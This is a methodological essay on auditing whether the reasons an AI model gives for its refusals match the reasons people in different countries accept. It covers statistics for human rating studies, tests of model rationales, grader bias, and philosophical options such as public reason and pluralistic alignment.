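Chance could account for some or all of this difference, so the result should be compared with its standard error, the typical size of its random error. Each rater's difference score is her average rating for honesty reasons minus her average for role reasons. If each group has 200 raters and these scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 (also an invented figure), the standard error of the interaction is √(2.0²/200 + 2.0²/200) = 0.20. As a rule of thumb, a result should be about twice its standard error before anyone takes it seriously.

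This calculation assumes that the auditor cares only about the behaviors she tested. Usually she wants to generalize to others, and the interaction may be large for family secrets but small for medical advice. Suppose its true size varies between behaviors with a standard deviation of 0.6. With *k* behaviors, the standard error becomes √(0.20² + 0.6²/*k*), which is about 0.23 for 24 behaviors and 0.36 for 4. More raters don't make up for too few behaviors:

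| Standard error (invented data) | 4 behaviors | 24 behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 raters per group | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 2,000 raters per group | 0.31 | 0.14 |

An interaction of 1.2 would be clear in all four designs. One of 0.5 would be barely detectable with 24 behaviors and 200 raters per group, but not with 4 behaviors and ten times as many raters. With only 4 behaviors, the auditor also can't estimate the variation between them well, so the true uncertainty is even larger. One warning sign is that the result changes a lot when she leaves out a single behavior.

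Comparisons within a country need large groups too. If the 200 Indian raters include 50 graduates from the north and 50 from the south, the standard error for the difference between them is 0.40 (2.0 × √(2/50)), before counting any variation between behaviors. Quotas of this size keep graduates or northerners from dominating the national average, but they are too small for comparing regions or classes.

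Paying 400 raters $13 an hour for half an hour each would cost $2,600. Platform fees, translators and offline recruiting are extra and could easily cost more than the raters.

### Response style and measurement invariance

Subtracting one rating from another doesn't cancel out a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. Suppose group B's true ratings are 4.9 and 5.3, but its members report only half of each rating's distance from the midpoint, 4. They would report 4.45 and 4.65, which would shrink their gap from −0.4 to −0.2 and the interaction from 1.2 to 1.0. The group would still appear to prefer the role reason, because moving every rating toward the midpoint by the same proportion can't reverse a preference.

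The squeeze is more misleading when both groups prefer the same reason. If group A's gap is 0.8 and group B's is 0.4, the groups might differ in how strongly they prefer it, or they might prefer it equally but use the scale differently. In the second case, group B's gaps should be about half of group A's for every pair of reasons, including pairs with a circular reason that nobody likes, and group B's members should rarely use 1 or 7. Asking raters to pick the best reason helps tell these cases apart, because that choice doesn't involve a scale.

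If the auditor averages several role reasons into one score, she has another assumption to check. Measurement invariance means that a set of items measures the same thing in the same way in every group. Researchers usually test it with a statistical model in which an unobserved attitude, such as a liking for role reasons, influences the ratings of all the items. They then make the model stricter in steps, as in *Exchange and Communal Orientations (ECO) scale*, which compares Poland and the United States:

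- **Configural invariance** means that the same items belong together in each country. It would fail if Indians took "I serve the whole family" as a statement about family duty and Americans took it as a job description. A shared score would then make no sense.
- **Metric invariance** means that each item is equally closely tied to the attitude in each country. The auditor can then compare relationships, such as whether older people like role reasons more.
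- **Scalar invariance** means that people with the same attitude give the same ratings, whichever country they live in. The auditor can then compare the countries' averages.

Scales often pass only some tests of measurement invariance. The questionnaires in *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* passed the metric test but failed the scalar one across Turkish- and English-speaking samples, so differences between the samples' averages should be interpreted with caution.

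An interaction can still be valid when the scalar test fails, provided the bias is the same for every item. If Indians rate every item a point lower than Americans with the same attitudes, the averages are misleading, but the gap between honesty and role reasons is not. If they rate only the role items lower, perhaps because of a clumsy translation, the gap is misleading too. When the scalar test fails, the auditor should therefore check which items are responsible before abandoning the comparison.

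### Agreement within and between groups

An average rating of 4 can mean that all the raters are lukewarm about a reason or that half love it and half hate it. The auditor also needs to measure agreement to tell whether a group shares a view.

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) measures how much the members of a group agree with each other and with people outside it. On both measures, 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The group association index is agreement inside the group divided by agreement with outsiders, so an index above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. To test whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffle the raters' demographic labels, keep the ratings unchanged, and count how often the random groups give an equally extreme result.

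The researchers applied the method to ratings of how offensive social media posts are. The ratings came from about 4,300 people in eight regions, including the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries). These are some of the results.

| Group | Agreement inside | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 |
| Sinosphere, all ages | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.00 |
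| Sinosphere, ages 30 to 50 | 0.033 | 0.082 | 0.41 |
| Sinosphere, over 50 | 0.137 | 0.061 | 2.23 |

Overall, raters in the Sinosphere agreed with each other no more than with outsiders. But those over 50 agreed with each other more than twice as much as with outsiders, while those aged 30 to 50 barely agreed with each other. An auditor who grouped raters only by region would have missed that the raters over 50 shared a distinct view.

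All these levels of agreement are low, and a little noise can change the ratio of two small numbers a lot. The index also shows only that a group's members think alike, not what they think. Response style can affect it too. Prabhakaran and colleagues counted any rating of 3 or more out of 5 as "offensive", so a group that avoids high numbers could seem to disagree with everyone else. In an audit of justifications, it is safer to calculate agreement on which of two reasons each rater preferred.

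### Testing whether a reason is common sense

A group can like a reason without treating it as common sense, since common sense also involves expecting others to accept it. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts developed a measure that covers both agreement and the expectation that others will agree. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* describes how 2,046 people each said whether they agreed with 50 statements, drawn from a collection of 4,407, and whether they thought most others would.

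Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, work through an example. Of 22 people, 19 agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 expected most others to agree. The statement gets two scores:

- **Consensus** is how close the group is to unanimity. If *p* is the share who agree, consensus is |2*p* − 1|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous answer. Here it is 2 × 0.864 − 1 = 0.73.
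- **Awareness** is the share who correctly predict what the majority thinks, here 0.95.

The overall score is the square root of their product, √(0.73 × 0.95) = 0.83, so a statement can't get a high overall score by scoring high on only one.

An auditor can calculate the same score for each reason within each group. These figures are invented:

| | Accept the reason | Expect most others to accept it | Score |
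|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty reason, group A | 90% | 95% | 0.87 |
| Role reason, group A | 70% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Honesty reason, group B | 75% | 45% | 0.47 |
| Role reason, group B | 85% | 95% | 0.82 |

Most people in both groups accept both reasons, so a study that measured only acceptance would show fairly modest differences. But the honesty reason is common sense only in group A, and the family roles reason is common sense only in group B. In group B, three quarters of people accept the honesty reason, but most of them don't expect their neighbors to accept it.

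To adapt the study for use across cultures, the auditor should define "most others" as most people where the rater lives. Otherwise, Indian raters may try to predict what Americans think. She should also report whether the majority accepts or rejects a reason, because a reason that nearly everyone rejects can score as high as one that nearly everyone accepts. And since common sense needs no argument, she should ask raters whether the reason needs further explanation.

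She also needs enough raters. In the original data, about 23 people judged each statement. When Nguyen, Watts and Whiting split the participants into random halves, the statements' scores in the two halves correlated at only 0.60. Scores from 200 raters per group would reach a reliability of about 0.96, by the Spearman-Brown formula.

Differences between groups may be small. Whiting and Watts found that what people considered common sense varied little with characteristics such as race and political leaning, and depended more on the statement being judged. But their participants all judged English statements on a single online platform, so this is weak evidence about differences between countries.

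## Testing the reasons a model gives

After people in each country have written and rated reasons, the auditor gives the model the same stories. She has it write its own reasons first, because it may produce a kind that no person gave, which she can then add to the set to be rated. Next, the model rates the reasons that people rated. She repeats both tests, changing only the language, the country or the wording each time.

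### Three tests with the same stories

The first test keeps the behavior fixed. The auditor tells the model what the assistant did, as she told the human writers, and asks for a one-sentence reason. The writers in each country gave 20 reasons for each of 24 behaviors, so she collects the same number from the model, starting a new conversation each time. Without the one-sentence limit, the model may mention honesty, its role and possible harm in a single answer, which makes every kind of reason look equally common. People who don't know where each reason came from then sort the model's reasons and the human ones together.

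In the second test, the model answers the raters' question, "How good a reason is this for what the assistant did?", on the same 1-to-7 scale. The auditor again looks at gaps between reasons. In the earlier invented ratings, group A rated the honesty reason 0.8 points above the role reason, and group B rated it 0.4 points below. A model that rates the honesty reason 6.4 and the role reason 5.5 has a gap of 0.9, close to group A's, even though it rates both reasons higher than group A did. The auditor also has the model choose between the two reasons, once in each order, in case it favors whichever comes first.

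A hundred answers from one model to the same question, unlike answers from a hundred raters, show only how much the model's answer varies by chance. This test therefore needs many behaviors too.

The two tests can give different results. *The Culture Within* (2026) reports that models pick a country's documented behavior from a list far more often than they produce it unprompted. Naming the country narrowed the gap to between 7 and 9 percentage points. Similarly, a model might rate the role reason highly but almost never offer it. Users mostly see the reasons a model offers, so a good result on the second test doesn't make up for a poor one on the first.

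The third test shows what the results depend on. These figures are invented:

| Version of the story | What changes | Honesty reasons |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country | nothing | 70% |
| Five English paraphrases | wording | 64–75% |
| English, "The family lives on the third floor" | an irrelevant detail | 69% |
| Hindi, no country | language | 66% |
| English, "The family lives in Delhi" | country | 48% |

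Switching to Hindi changes the share by 4 points, no more than rewording the English does. Naming Delhi changes it by 22 points, so the model can produce other reasons but rarely does unless the prompt says where the family lives. Without the paraphrases and the irrelevant detail, the auditor could easily have reported an effect of Hindi. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) cites research in which adding random strings to a question changed answers about as much as cultural prompts did.

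A prompt can set the culture through a fact in the story, such as "The family lives in Delhi", or through an instruction to play a part, such as "Answer as an average Indian". The instruction tests what the model knows about Indians and reveals little about what it offers an Indian user. Names such as Priya or Emily also suggest a country, so they should stay the same when only the language changes. The story also shouldn't mention what families there expect, because a stated norm can sway the answer. In *The Culture Within*, three models that read a false norm picked the documented behavior only 29 to 44 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing between the two options.

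### A stated reason need not be the cause

The reasons a model gives in these tests, like any rationale, may not be what caused its behavior. In the first test, the model even justifies a refusal it did not make. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compares models' moral reasons with people's, and treats the models' reasons only as statements that people can inspect and dispute.

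An auditor can partly check a stated reason by removing the fact it depends on. Suppose the model refuses to hide the daughter's news in 90 of 100 conversations, usually saying that it serves the parents too. The auditor then reruns the conversations with an account that belongs only to the daughter. If the model now refuses only 30 times, the shared account mattered to its decision, as the stated reason implies. If it still refuses 88 times and now cites honesty, it didn't need the original reason to refuse. Serving the parents could still have contributed to the earlier refusals, because either reason might have been enough on its own.

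The auditor should therefore write "the model usually cites honesty" and not "the model refuses because it values honesty".

### When another model does the sorting

Sorting thousands of reasons by hand is slow, so researchers often use another model to do it. That model may have the same bias the audit is meant to detect. For example, it might file "parents and their child should be able to trust each other" under honesty, and the results would then not show trust as a separate reason.

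The choice of grader can greatly change a result. For *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) collected 588 story morals from people and had two models label the values in each. GPT-4o labeled 35.9 percent of the morals as containing none of ten standard values, while Gemini did so for only 4.8 percent. The values still ranked in a similar order with both graders, so an auditor can trust a ranking more than a percentage.

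Both graders found at least one value in nearly all the morals that models wrote. Models may state values more plainly than people do, or the graders, which are also models, may recognize values more easily in text like their own. Only human graders could settle this. Adding a second grader model from another country is a sensible precaution, but two models that learned from much of the same text can agree and both be wrong.

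Suppose half of a set of reasons are about honesty and half about roles, and the grader files a fifth of the role reasons under honesty. It will report 60 percent honesty and 40 percent roles. If it makes this mistake equally often with human and model reasons, a real difference of 30 points between their shares of role reasons shrinks to 24. But suppose the grader misfiles 20 percent of the human role reasons and only 5 percent of the model's, because the model's are more explicit. If role reasons made up half of both sets, the grader would report 47.5 percent for the model and 40 percent for the humans, a difference of 7.5 points that doesn't exist.

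People from each country should therefore sort a random sample of about 200 reasons from each source and language, and the auditor should report the grader's error rate for each group. A grader that does well on a simpler task may still sort reasons badly. In a study of which countries models mention, described below, a grader was right in 98 percent of 264 checks, but spotting a country in an answer is much easier than distinguishing reasons about trust from reasons about honesty.

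### The dispute over thinking styles

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, reported that OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE reasoned more holistically in Chinese than in English, as research on human thinking styles might lead us to expect. An auditor could use such a difference to predict how a model's justifications would change with the language. Both models were also more interdependent in Chinese, meaning they put more weight on ties to others.

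Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, reports that the models gave the situation more weight in Chinese than in English when rating how far it or personality had caused someone's behavior. In Chinese, they also more often rejected a valid argument with an absurd conclusion: everything made from plants is healthy, cigarettes are made from plants, so cigarettes are healthy. When the researchers asked for advertising advice, GPT tended to recommend an insurance slogan about "your family's future" in Chinese and one about "your peace of mind" in English, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*.

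Sun and Wang (2025) object in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* that two models and 4 to 12 items per task are too few to support a general claim. They tested eight models on 30 to 60 items per experiment and found almost no overall effect of language. On a scale from 0 to 1, average ratings of how likely people and relationships are to change differed by 0.005 between languages. Individual models shifted in different directions. When predicting how relationships would develop, GPT-4.1 gave higher ratings in Chinese, while Kimi K2 gave lower ones.

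Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, tested an American and a Chinese model in English and Chinese. Language affected attribution in the expected direction, but the effect was small. On average, the models rated causes in the individual 4.68 out of 7 in Chinese and 4.74 in English, and causes in the group 3.05 in Chinese and 2.93 in English. Other results were the reverse of the human pattern. For instance, the models mentioned more objects when describing pictures in English than in Chinese.

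| | Lu and colleagues | Sun and Wang | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models answering in text | GPT-4, ERNIE 3.5 | Eight, including GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5 | GPT-4o, ERNIE 4.5 |
| Items | 4 to 12 per task | 30 to 60 per experiment | One scenario for attribution |
| Runs | 100 per language | Randomness set to zero | 100 per model and language |
| National role in the prompt | Only in a separate test | "Average Chinese person" for attribution | None in the sample prompts |
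| Effect of language | Consistent | Rare and mostly small | Mixed, sometimes reversed |

Sun and Wang's attribution experiment is weaker than its size suggests, because they told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction made English answers resemble Chinese ones, so they too would expect little difference between the languages here. Sun and Wang also ran prompts without a role and report that the role made no significant difference, but the detailed results in their paper come from the prompts that included it.

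That experiment may have another problem, because the published statistics suggest that Sun and Wang averaged the four ratings the models gave for each scenario. Unless they reversed the scale for some of the ratings, a shift from personality to circumstances would raise some and lower others, and the average would barely change. Their experiment on arguments is also hard to interpret, because the methods section describes arguments that fit or conflict with collectivist values, while the results section compares knowledge questions with reasoning questions. Sun and Wang also had to write new items because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs.

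Averages can hide effects in Hu and colleagues' research too. In a version of the triad task, the two models' average score for pairing things by relationship was almost the same in Chinese (7.10) and English (7.04). But ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English, so GPT-4o must have scored about 8.9 and 7.3. Language changed both models' scores by about 1.5 points, in opposite directions, and only GPT-4o followed the human pattern of scoring higher in Chinese.

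Lu and colleagues showed that two older models answered a small set of questions differently in two languages. Sun and Wang showed that newer models don't all shift in the same way, which contradicts a general rule but not the original result. Hu and colleagues' figures suggest that the effect depends on the model and the task. An auditor therefore can't assume that a language effect from any of these studies applies to the model she is auditing, and has to measure it in that model.

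Hu and colleagues found that ERNIE, when tested in English, gave the highest possible ratings to calm, pleasant feelings in all 100 runs. If a model in the second test similarly rates every justification 7, its ratings don't show which ones it prefers, and the auditor has to rely on its choices between pairs.

### Matching verdicts, different reasons

The thinking-style studies used general psychological tasks, but other researchers have compared the moral reasons that models and people give. Machidon and colleagues had people and models judge 500 short moral cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each agreed with most of the human annotators in 88 to 89 percent of cases.

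Their reasons matched much less well. For everyday wrongs, annotators and models chose from ten principles, such as harm, honesty and keeping promises. The researchers measured overlap as the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose. If one picks harm and respect and the other picks harm and honesty, the overlap is 1/3. Overlap averaged 0.35 between a person and a model, but only 0.42 between two people. Most of the apparent gap between people and models is therefore ordinary human disagreement, and an auditor who reported only the 0.35 would exaggerate how much the model differs from people.

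The three leading models' reasons overlapped by 0.69, so finding the same reasons in several models doesn't show that people widely share them. Some differences between the models and the annotators were systematic. In one case, someone says he doesn't have to pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators on this case labeled it irrelevant to the toll, while every model labeled it morally wrong. In cases about excuses, keeping promises was the annotators' most common principle (27 percent), and models cited it much less often. An auditor might therefore check whether a model also omits the trust reason in the family example. There were only five annotators, all from Central Europe, so the study can't show whose reasons the models resemble.

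In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on moral dilemmas in six languages. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with people's choices, the models scored 0.75 on the UniMoral dilemmas in English but 0.32 in Hindi. If people's answers split evenly between the two options, a model that always chose the same option would score about 0.33. The Hindi result may therefore reflect trouble with the task more than a different morality.

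The reasons varied less than the verdicts. Farid and colleagues used Llama 3.3 to classify the reasons given by another model, Qwen3.5-27B. Weighing consequences was the most common approach in five languages (38 to 56 percent), while duty was the most common in Hindi (38 percent). An expert checked 20 answers in English and 20 in Hindi, and Llama's average error was twice as large in Hindi (0.14 against 0.07), so the Hindi result is less certain than the English one. The categories are also broad. "Hiding this could hurt your parents" and "telling them could hurt your career" both count as weighing consequences, yet parents in Punjab and their daughter in Toronto could disagree strongly about which is the better reason.

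Farid and colleagues searched the training text of OLMo-2-32B, a model whose training data is public, to see where its reasons come from. Only about 3 percent of the text in its English answers matched training text word for word. Of the documents containing matches, 96 percent came from pretraining, the initial stage of training. But pretraining supplies far more text than later stages, so it would probably supply most of the matches anyway. They also note that a match doesn't show that a document caused a judgment. An auditor can use this kind of tracing to find documents to read, but not to determine whose reasons the fine-tuning added.

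Wu and Piper's study of story morals is closer to the first test, because people and models wrote their own answers. For each of 14 stories, three people in each of 14 language groups wrote a moral. The morals hardly differed by language. On a measure of similarity in meaning where 1 is identical, morals from different language groups averaged 0.42, and morals from the same group averaged only 0.011 higher, a borderline result.

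GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash varied even less across languages, although the researchers told them to answer as a native speaker from each country. For one story, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals mentioned justice. The researchers had discarded about 12 percent of the human morals because they looked machine-written. Removing them could have exaggerated the contrast, but putting them back did not change the conclusion.

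Readers in a separate survey still preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, even to those from their own culture. This complicates using human ratings in an audit. Raters in every country may like a model's justifications simply because they are well written, even if the model leaves out reasons that people in some of those countries would have given. The auditor therefore needs to compare which reasons appear as well as how much people like the justifications.

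### What fine-tuning does to cultural references

The best comparison of models before and after fine-tuning looks at which countries they discuss, not the reasons they give. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked models questions such as what values shape family life, and let them choose which country to discuss. In English, the models concentrated on the United States and Japan much more after fine-tuning than before.

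The researchers measured how evenly each model spread its answers across countries, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. OLMo-2-7B's score fell from 0.84 to 0.63 after training on example answers, and later training barely changed it. The model also named more countries than before, 151 instead of 102, so a simple count would have made it look more diverse. Evenness fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons between original and fully trained models, though some drops were small.

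The models came from American, Chinese and French developers, so a narrow set of references doesn't necessarily reflect the developer's culture. Which countries dominate also depends on the task. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) found that models defaulted overwhelmingly to English-speaking cultures. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) reports that the data for later training stages contains fewer explicit cultural references, which may be one cause of the narrowing.

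These results don't show that fine-tuning also narrows the reasons a model gives, since a model that mentions Kyoto whenever it discusses families may still cite honesty to justify its refusals. *Whose Norms?* (2026) offers slightly more direct evidence. It found that fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models were more likely than the original models to let personal preferences count when they conflicted with cultural norms. In the family example, this would favor the daughter. The link between this shift and particular training goals is only a correlation.

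### Measuring the distance to each group

Once the reasons are sorted, the auditor can compare the model's mixture with each group's. These shares are invented:

| | Honesty | Role | Harm | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70% | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Group A | 45% | 20% | 25% | 10% |
| Group B | 25% | 35% | 15% | 25% |

A simple measure of distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

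- From group A: (25 + 10 + 10 + 5) ÷ 2 = 25 points
- From group B: (45 + 25 + 0 + 20) ÷ 2 = 45 points

Halving the sum avoids counting each difference twice, since a model that gives one kind of reason too often must give others too rarely. The result is the share of the model's reasons that would have to change kind to match a group's mixture, which is 25% for group A and 45% for group B.

The model's mix of reasons is closer to group A's than to group B's, but it would be wrong to say that the model thinks like group A. It cites honesty far more often than group A does, and roles and trust only half as often. Group B cites honesty less than group A, and roles and trust more. Harm makes up the same share of the model's reasons as of group B's. Members of group A could also reasonably complain about how much the model relies on honesty.

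One possible explanation is that the model exaggerates the reasons that are already common in group A. Squaring group A's shares and rescaling them to add up to 100 gives about 64, 13, 20 and 3, which is only 7.5 points from the model's shares. Training that keeps the most popular reason for each request could have this effect. The calculation doesn't prove that this happened, but an auditor could check the training records for it.

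Two sets of 480 reasons drawn from group A's mixture would typically differ by about 4 points by chance alone, and by more if the reasons for each behavior resembled one another. The auditor can estimate this chance distance for her own data by repeatedly splitting group A's writers at random, measuring the distance between the halves, and adjusting for the smaller size of each half.

She should also calculate the distance for each behavior before averaging. Suppose people cite honesty for one refusal and roles for another, while the model does the reverse. The combined shares would be identical and the distance would be zero, even though the model never gave the reason that people gave. With only 20 reasons per behavior, chance affects each of these distances much more than the combined one, so she needs to compare them with distances from random splits of the same size.

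Machidon and colleagues use a related measure, the average absolute difference per category, which depends on the number of categories. For group A it would be 12.5 points with the four categories here, but 5 points if the auditor added six categories that nobody used. Half the sum of the absolute differences would be 25 points in both cases.

If the developer provides the model from before fine-tuning, the auditor can measure its distance from each group too. Such a model continues text and may not answer questions reliably, so she gives both versions the same story followed by the unfinished sentence "I won't hide this, because". Suppose the earlier version's shares are 50, 20, 20 and 10. That puts it 5 points from group A and 30 from group B, while the fine-tuned version is 25 and 45 points away. Fine-tuning has moved the model away from both groups. An auditor who tested only the fine-tuned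 version would probably have described this as a bias toward A.

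## What to do when a difference is found

Suppose the audit finds that readers in Chicago prefer the honesty reason for the refusal, readers in Delhi prefer the role reason, and the model nearly always cites honesty. The developer can't decide from the ratings alone whether to change anything. A majority in a country can accept a bad reason, as many people once accepted reasons for slavery, and the fact that Americans wrote the honesty reason doesn't make it a bad one.

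More data won't solve this problem. Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that people can be mistaken about what they ought to do, so a developer can't make an AI system ethical just by having it learn from people's choices. *Justice After Identity* (2026) likewise treats people's preferences as evidence about how AI should behave but not as the final standard. The developer therefore needs a view about what makes a reason good enough to use.

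### Universalism, relativism and public reason

A universalist thinks a good reason is good everywhere, allowing for differences in circumstances. If honesty justifies a refusal in Chicago, it justifies the same refusal in Delhi, whatever readers there think. On this view, the developer's job is to find the best reasons and train the model on them. The best objection is that a developer who had found the right reasons might still be unable to convince anyone else. Gabriel takes from the political philosopher John Rawls the idea that reasonable people will continue to hold different values, however much they argue. Building one moral theory into a technology that everyone uses would impose it on people who reject it. A universalist can reply that a reason is no worse for being unpopular, but that doesn't give a company the right to choose for everyone.

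A relativist holds that a reason is good or bad only by the standards of a particular culture. This view works well for etiquette but gives people no protection against their own culture. Gabriel objects that a naive relativist would have to let whoever governs a territory decide how AI is used there, even if the majority supports something oppressive. Relativism also gives no answer when a conversation involves two cultures. If the parents grew up in Punjab and the daughter in Toronto, the developer still has to decide whose standards apply to her message.

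People who hold the public-reason position look for terms that people with different moral views can all accept. Gabriel adopts this position for AI, arguing that the task is to find fair principles rather than the true moral theory. He considers three ways to find them. The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. For example, some people support human rights because they consider life sacred, and others because rights promote welfare. The second is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. The third is to combine people's views by a fair procedure, such as a vote.

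The audit's finding may be harmless if readers in both cities accept the refusal, each for their own reason. They would then have an overlapping consensus, which means they agree on what matters most. But the honesty and role reasons can lead to different behavior if the account is the daughter's alone, so the consensus has to cover such cases too.

The best objection to public reason is that it isn't neutral. Gabriel's argument starts from the premise that people are free and equal. Someone who believes that a daughter owes her parents obedience may feel that this premise favors the daughter from the outset. A defender can answer that every procedure needs a starting premise, and that this one excludes fewer people than a complete moral theory would. That is a good argument for preferring public reason, but it doesn't make the premise neutral.

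### One refusal under five options

The developer has five main options. In each row of this table, the assistant still declines to hide the news and doesn't report it to the parents.

| Option | What the assistant might say |
|---|---|
| Widen the pool | "I won't hide this, because I serve the whole family, your parents included." |
| Keep several reasons | "I won't hide this, because I am committed to being honest and I serve your parents too." |
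| Prefer reasons all groups accept | "I won't hide this, because parents and their child should be able to trust each other." |
| Adapt to the user's culture | In Chicago, the honesty reason; in Delhi, the role reason |
| Leave the reason and disclose its source | "I won't hide this, because I am committed to being honest," with a link to a note on who wrote the principle |

The first row applies if the role reason is preferred in the wider pool, and the third applies if both groups accept the trust reason. After any retraining, the auditor should retest the model's behavior.

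### Widen the pool

The developer can ask people in more countries to write and rate reasons, or can build the model's constitution from what they write. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) tried the second approach, using annotators' explanations of why they preferred one AI answer to another and general statements from the PRISM dataset about how AI should behave. A language model rewrote these texts as short principles. The researchers then grouped similar principles, had a model summarize each group and kept the summaries that scored best.

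They used explanations because a choice doesn't reveal the reason for it. In one example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two answers politely ask what this means. The annotator preferred the longer answer. A model given only this choice might infer that the annotator liked detail, but the annotator's complaint was that the shorter answer sounded snarky and dismissive.

Survey participants preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from choices alone, both for themselves and for general use, and considered it more pluralistic. But models trained on the two constitutions performed about equally well on standard benchmarks. The main difference was that the model trained on the new constitution emphasized ethics, safety and non-discrimination more. People may therefore prefer one constitution to another even when the two produce similar assistants.

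Selection can also undo the benefit of a wider pool. Bell and colleagues scored some principles by how many choices they predicted and others by how close they were to the rest, so an unusual reason could still be dropped. As in the earlier example with invented ratings, even a balanced pool may change nothing if the developer keeps only the winner.

There may not even be a clear winner. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three reasons like this:

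- Group 1: honesty, role, harm
- Group 2: role, harm, honesty
- Group 3: harm, honesty, role

Two of the three groups prefer the honesty reason to the role reason, two prefer the role reason to the harm reason, and two prefer the harm reason to the honesty reason. Whichever reason the developer chooses, a majority of the groups prefers another one. Gabriel cites a long line of such results, beginning with the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet.

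Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov raise a more basic objection in a 2025 article, which MINT discusses in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*. They argue that crowdsourcing, human feedback and written constitutions all fail to give a model's answers to morally controversial questions enough justification or political legitimacy. If they are right, a wider pool makes the reasons more representative but doesn't give the developer the authority to choose among them.

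### Keep several reasons for each behavior

Instead of choosing one reason, the developer can keep several good rationales for the same refusal in the training data. What the model should do with them depends on the kind of pluralism the developer wants. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three kinds:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a public considers acceptable.
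- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer about as often as people in a chosen population do.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model takes on a particular perspective when someone asks it to.

In the family example, an Overton-pluralistic assistant would cite both honesty and its role. A reader who finds one reason odd would still get the other, but the answer would be longer, and the odd reason could weaken the good one. A distributionally pluralistic assistant would cite honesty in some conversations and its role in others. The daughter might then hear different reasons for the same refusal on Monday and Tuesday, and conclude that neither was sincere.

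Models may also fail to use some of the considerations they identify. In *MET*, Lee and colleagues had a small model select moral considerations relevant to a dilemma and then reason from them. In a small sample of its English answers, the model used only 52 percent of the considerations it had selected, and 61 percent after further training. In Chinese, the figures were 32 and 37 percent. They add that the model sometimes mentioned more considerations without weighing them against each other. An assistant that lists honesty and family duty may likewise fail to work out what to do when they conflict.

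### Prefer reasons that all groups accept

The developer can also rank reasons by the acceptance rate in whichever group accepts each one least. In the earlier invented figures, 90 percent of group A and 75 percent of group B accepted the honesty reason, while 70 and 85 percent accepted the role reason. Suppose 80 percent of each group accepts the trust reason. If the groups are the same size, honesty has the highest average (82.5 percent, against 80 for trust and 77.5 for role). But trust has the highest minimum (80 percent, against 75 for honesty and 70 for role), so the developer would choose it even though each group has another reason that more of its members accept.

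Such reasons probably exist, since many societies share some values. Gabriel also notes that scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But he points out that rights not to be harmed have wide support but give limited guidance, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance and have less support. He also discusses a review that found that 84 AI ethics documents converged on five principles, such as fairness and transparency, but differed substantially on what those principles mean.

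Justifications could become vague in the same way. Nearly everyone might accept "I won't hide this, because that would be wrong", but the daughter would learn nothing from it. The auditor can check for this by asking raters to predict from each reason what the assistant would do in a slightly different case. If they can't, the reason is probably too vague to be useful.

Every additional group can also lower a reason's minimum, so an audit of thirty countries may find no reason that passes. A high minimum across countries can hide a minority within them. If the 20 percent who reject the trust reason are mostly young women who have kept secrets from their parents for good reasons, the people most likely to hear the assistant's "shared" reason don't accept it.

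### Adapt reasons to the user's culture

Adapting reasons is a form of steerable pluralism in which the user's culture determines the perspective. Two 2026 projects come close to testing it, but neither was about justifying an assistant's refusals.

*PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained separate versions of a small Llama model for the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy, using people's choices between AI answers in the Community Alignment dataset. Another model, Qwen, received a short demographic description of each person and the answer that person had chosen. It wrote rationales for the choice based on theories of personality, national culture, personal values, moral foundations and beliefs about the world. The Llama models saw these rationales during training but were scored only on how well they favored the chosen answer. The researchers did this to keep the models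 from memorizing one rationale when several are equally plausible for any choice.

They then scored the models' answers against survey results and descriptions of local norms, on a scale where 1 is best. Training on rationales raised the scores, and rationales based on theories raised them more. The Indian version scored 0.738 with theory-based rationales, 0.676 with rationales that used no theories, and 0.653 without rationales. In France, the scores were 0.647, 0.632 and 0.613. But on the moral questions, which are the closest to an audit of justifications, rationales without theories did slightly better than theory-based ones in India, Brazil and France.

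These scores measure how well a model predicts people's answers, not whether Indians would find the rationales sensible. The two annotators who checked a sample judged only how well each rationale applied its theory to the person described.

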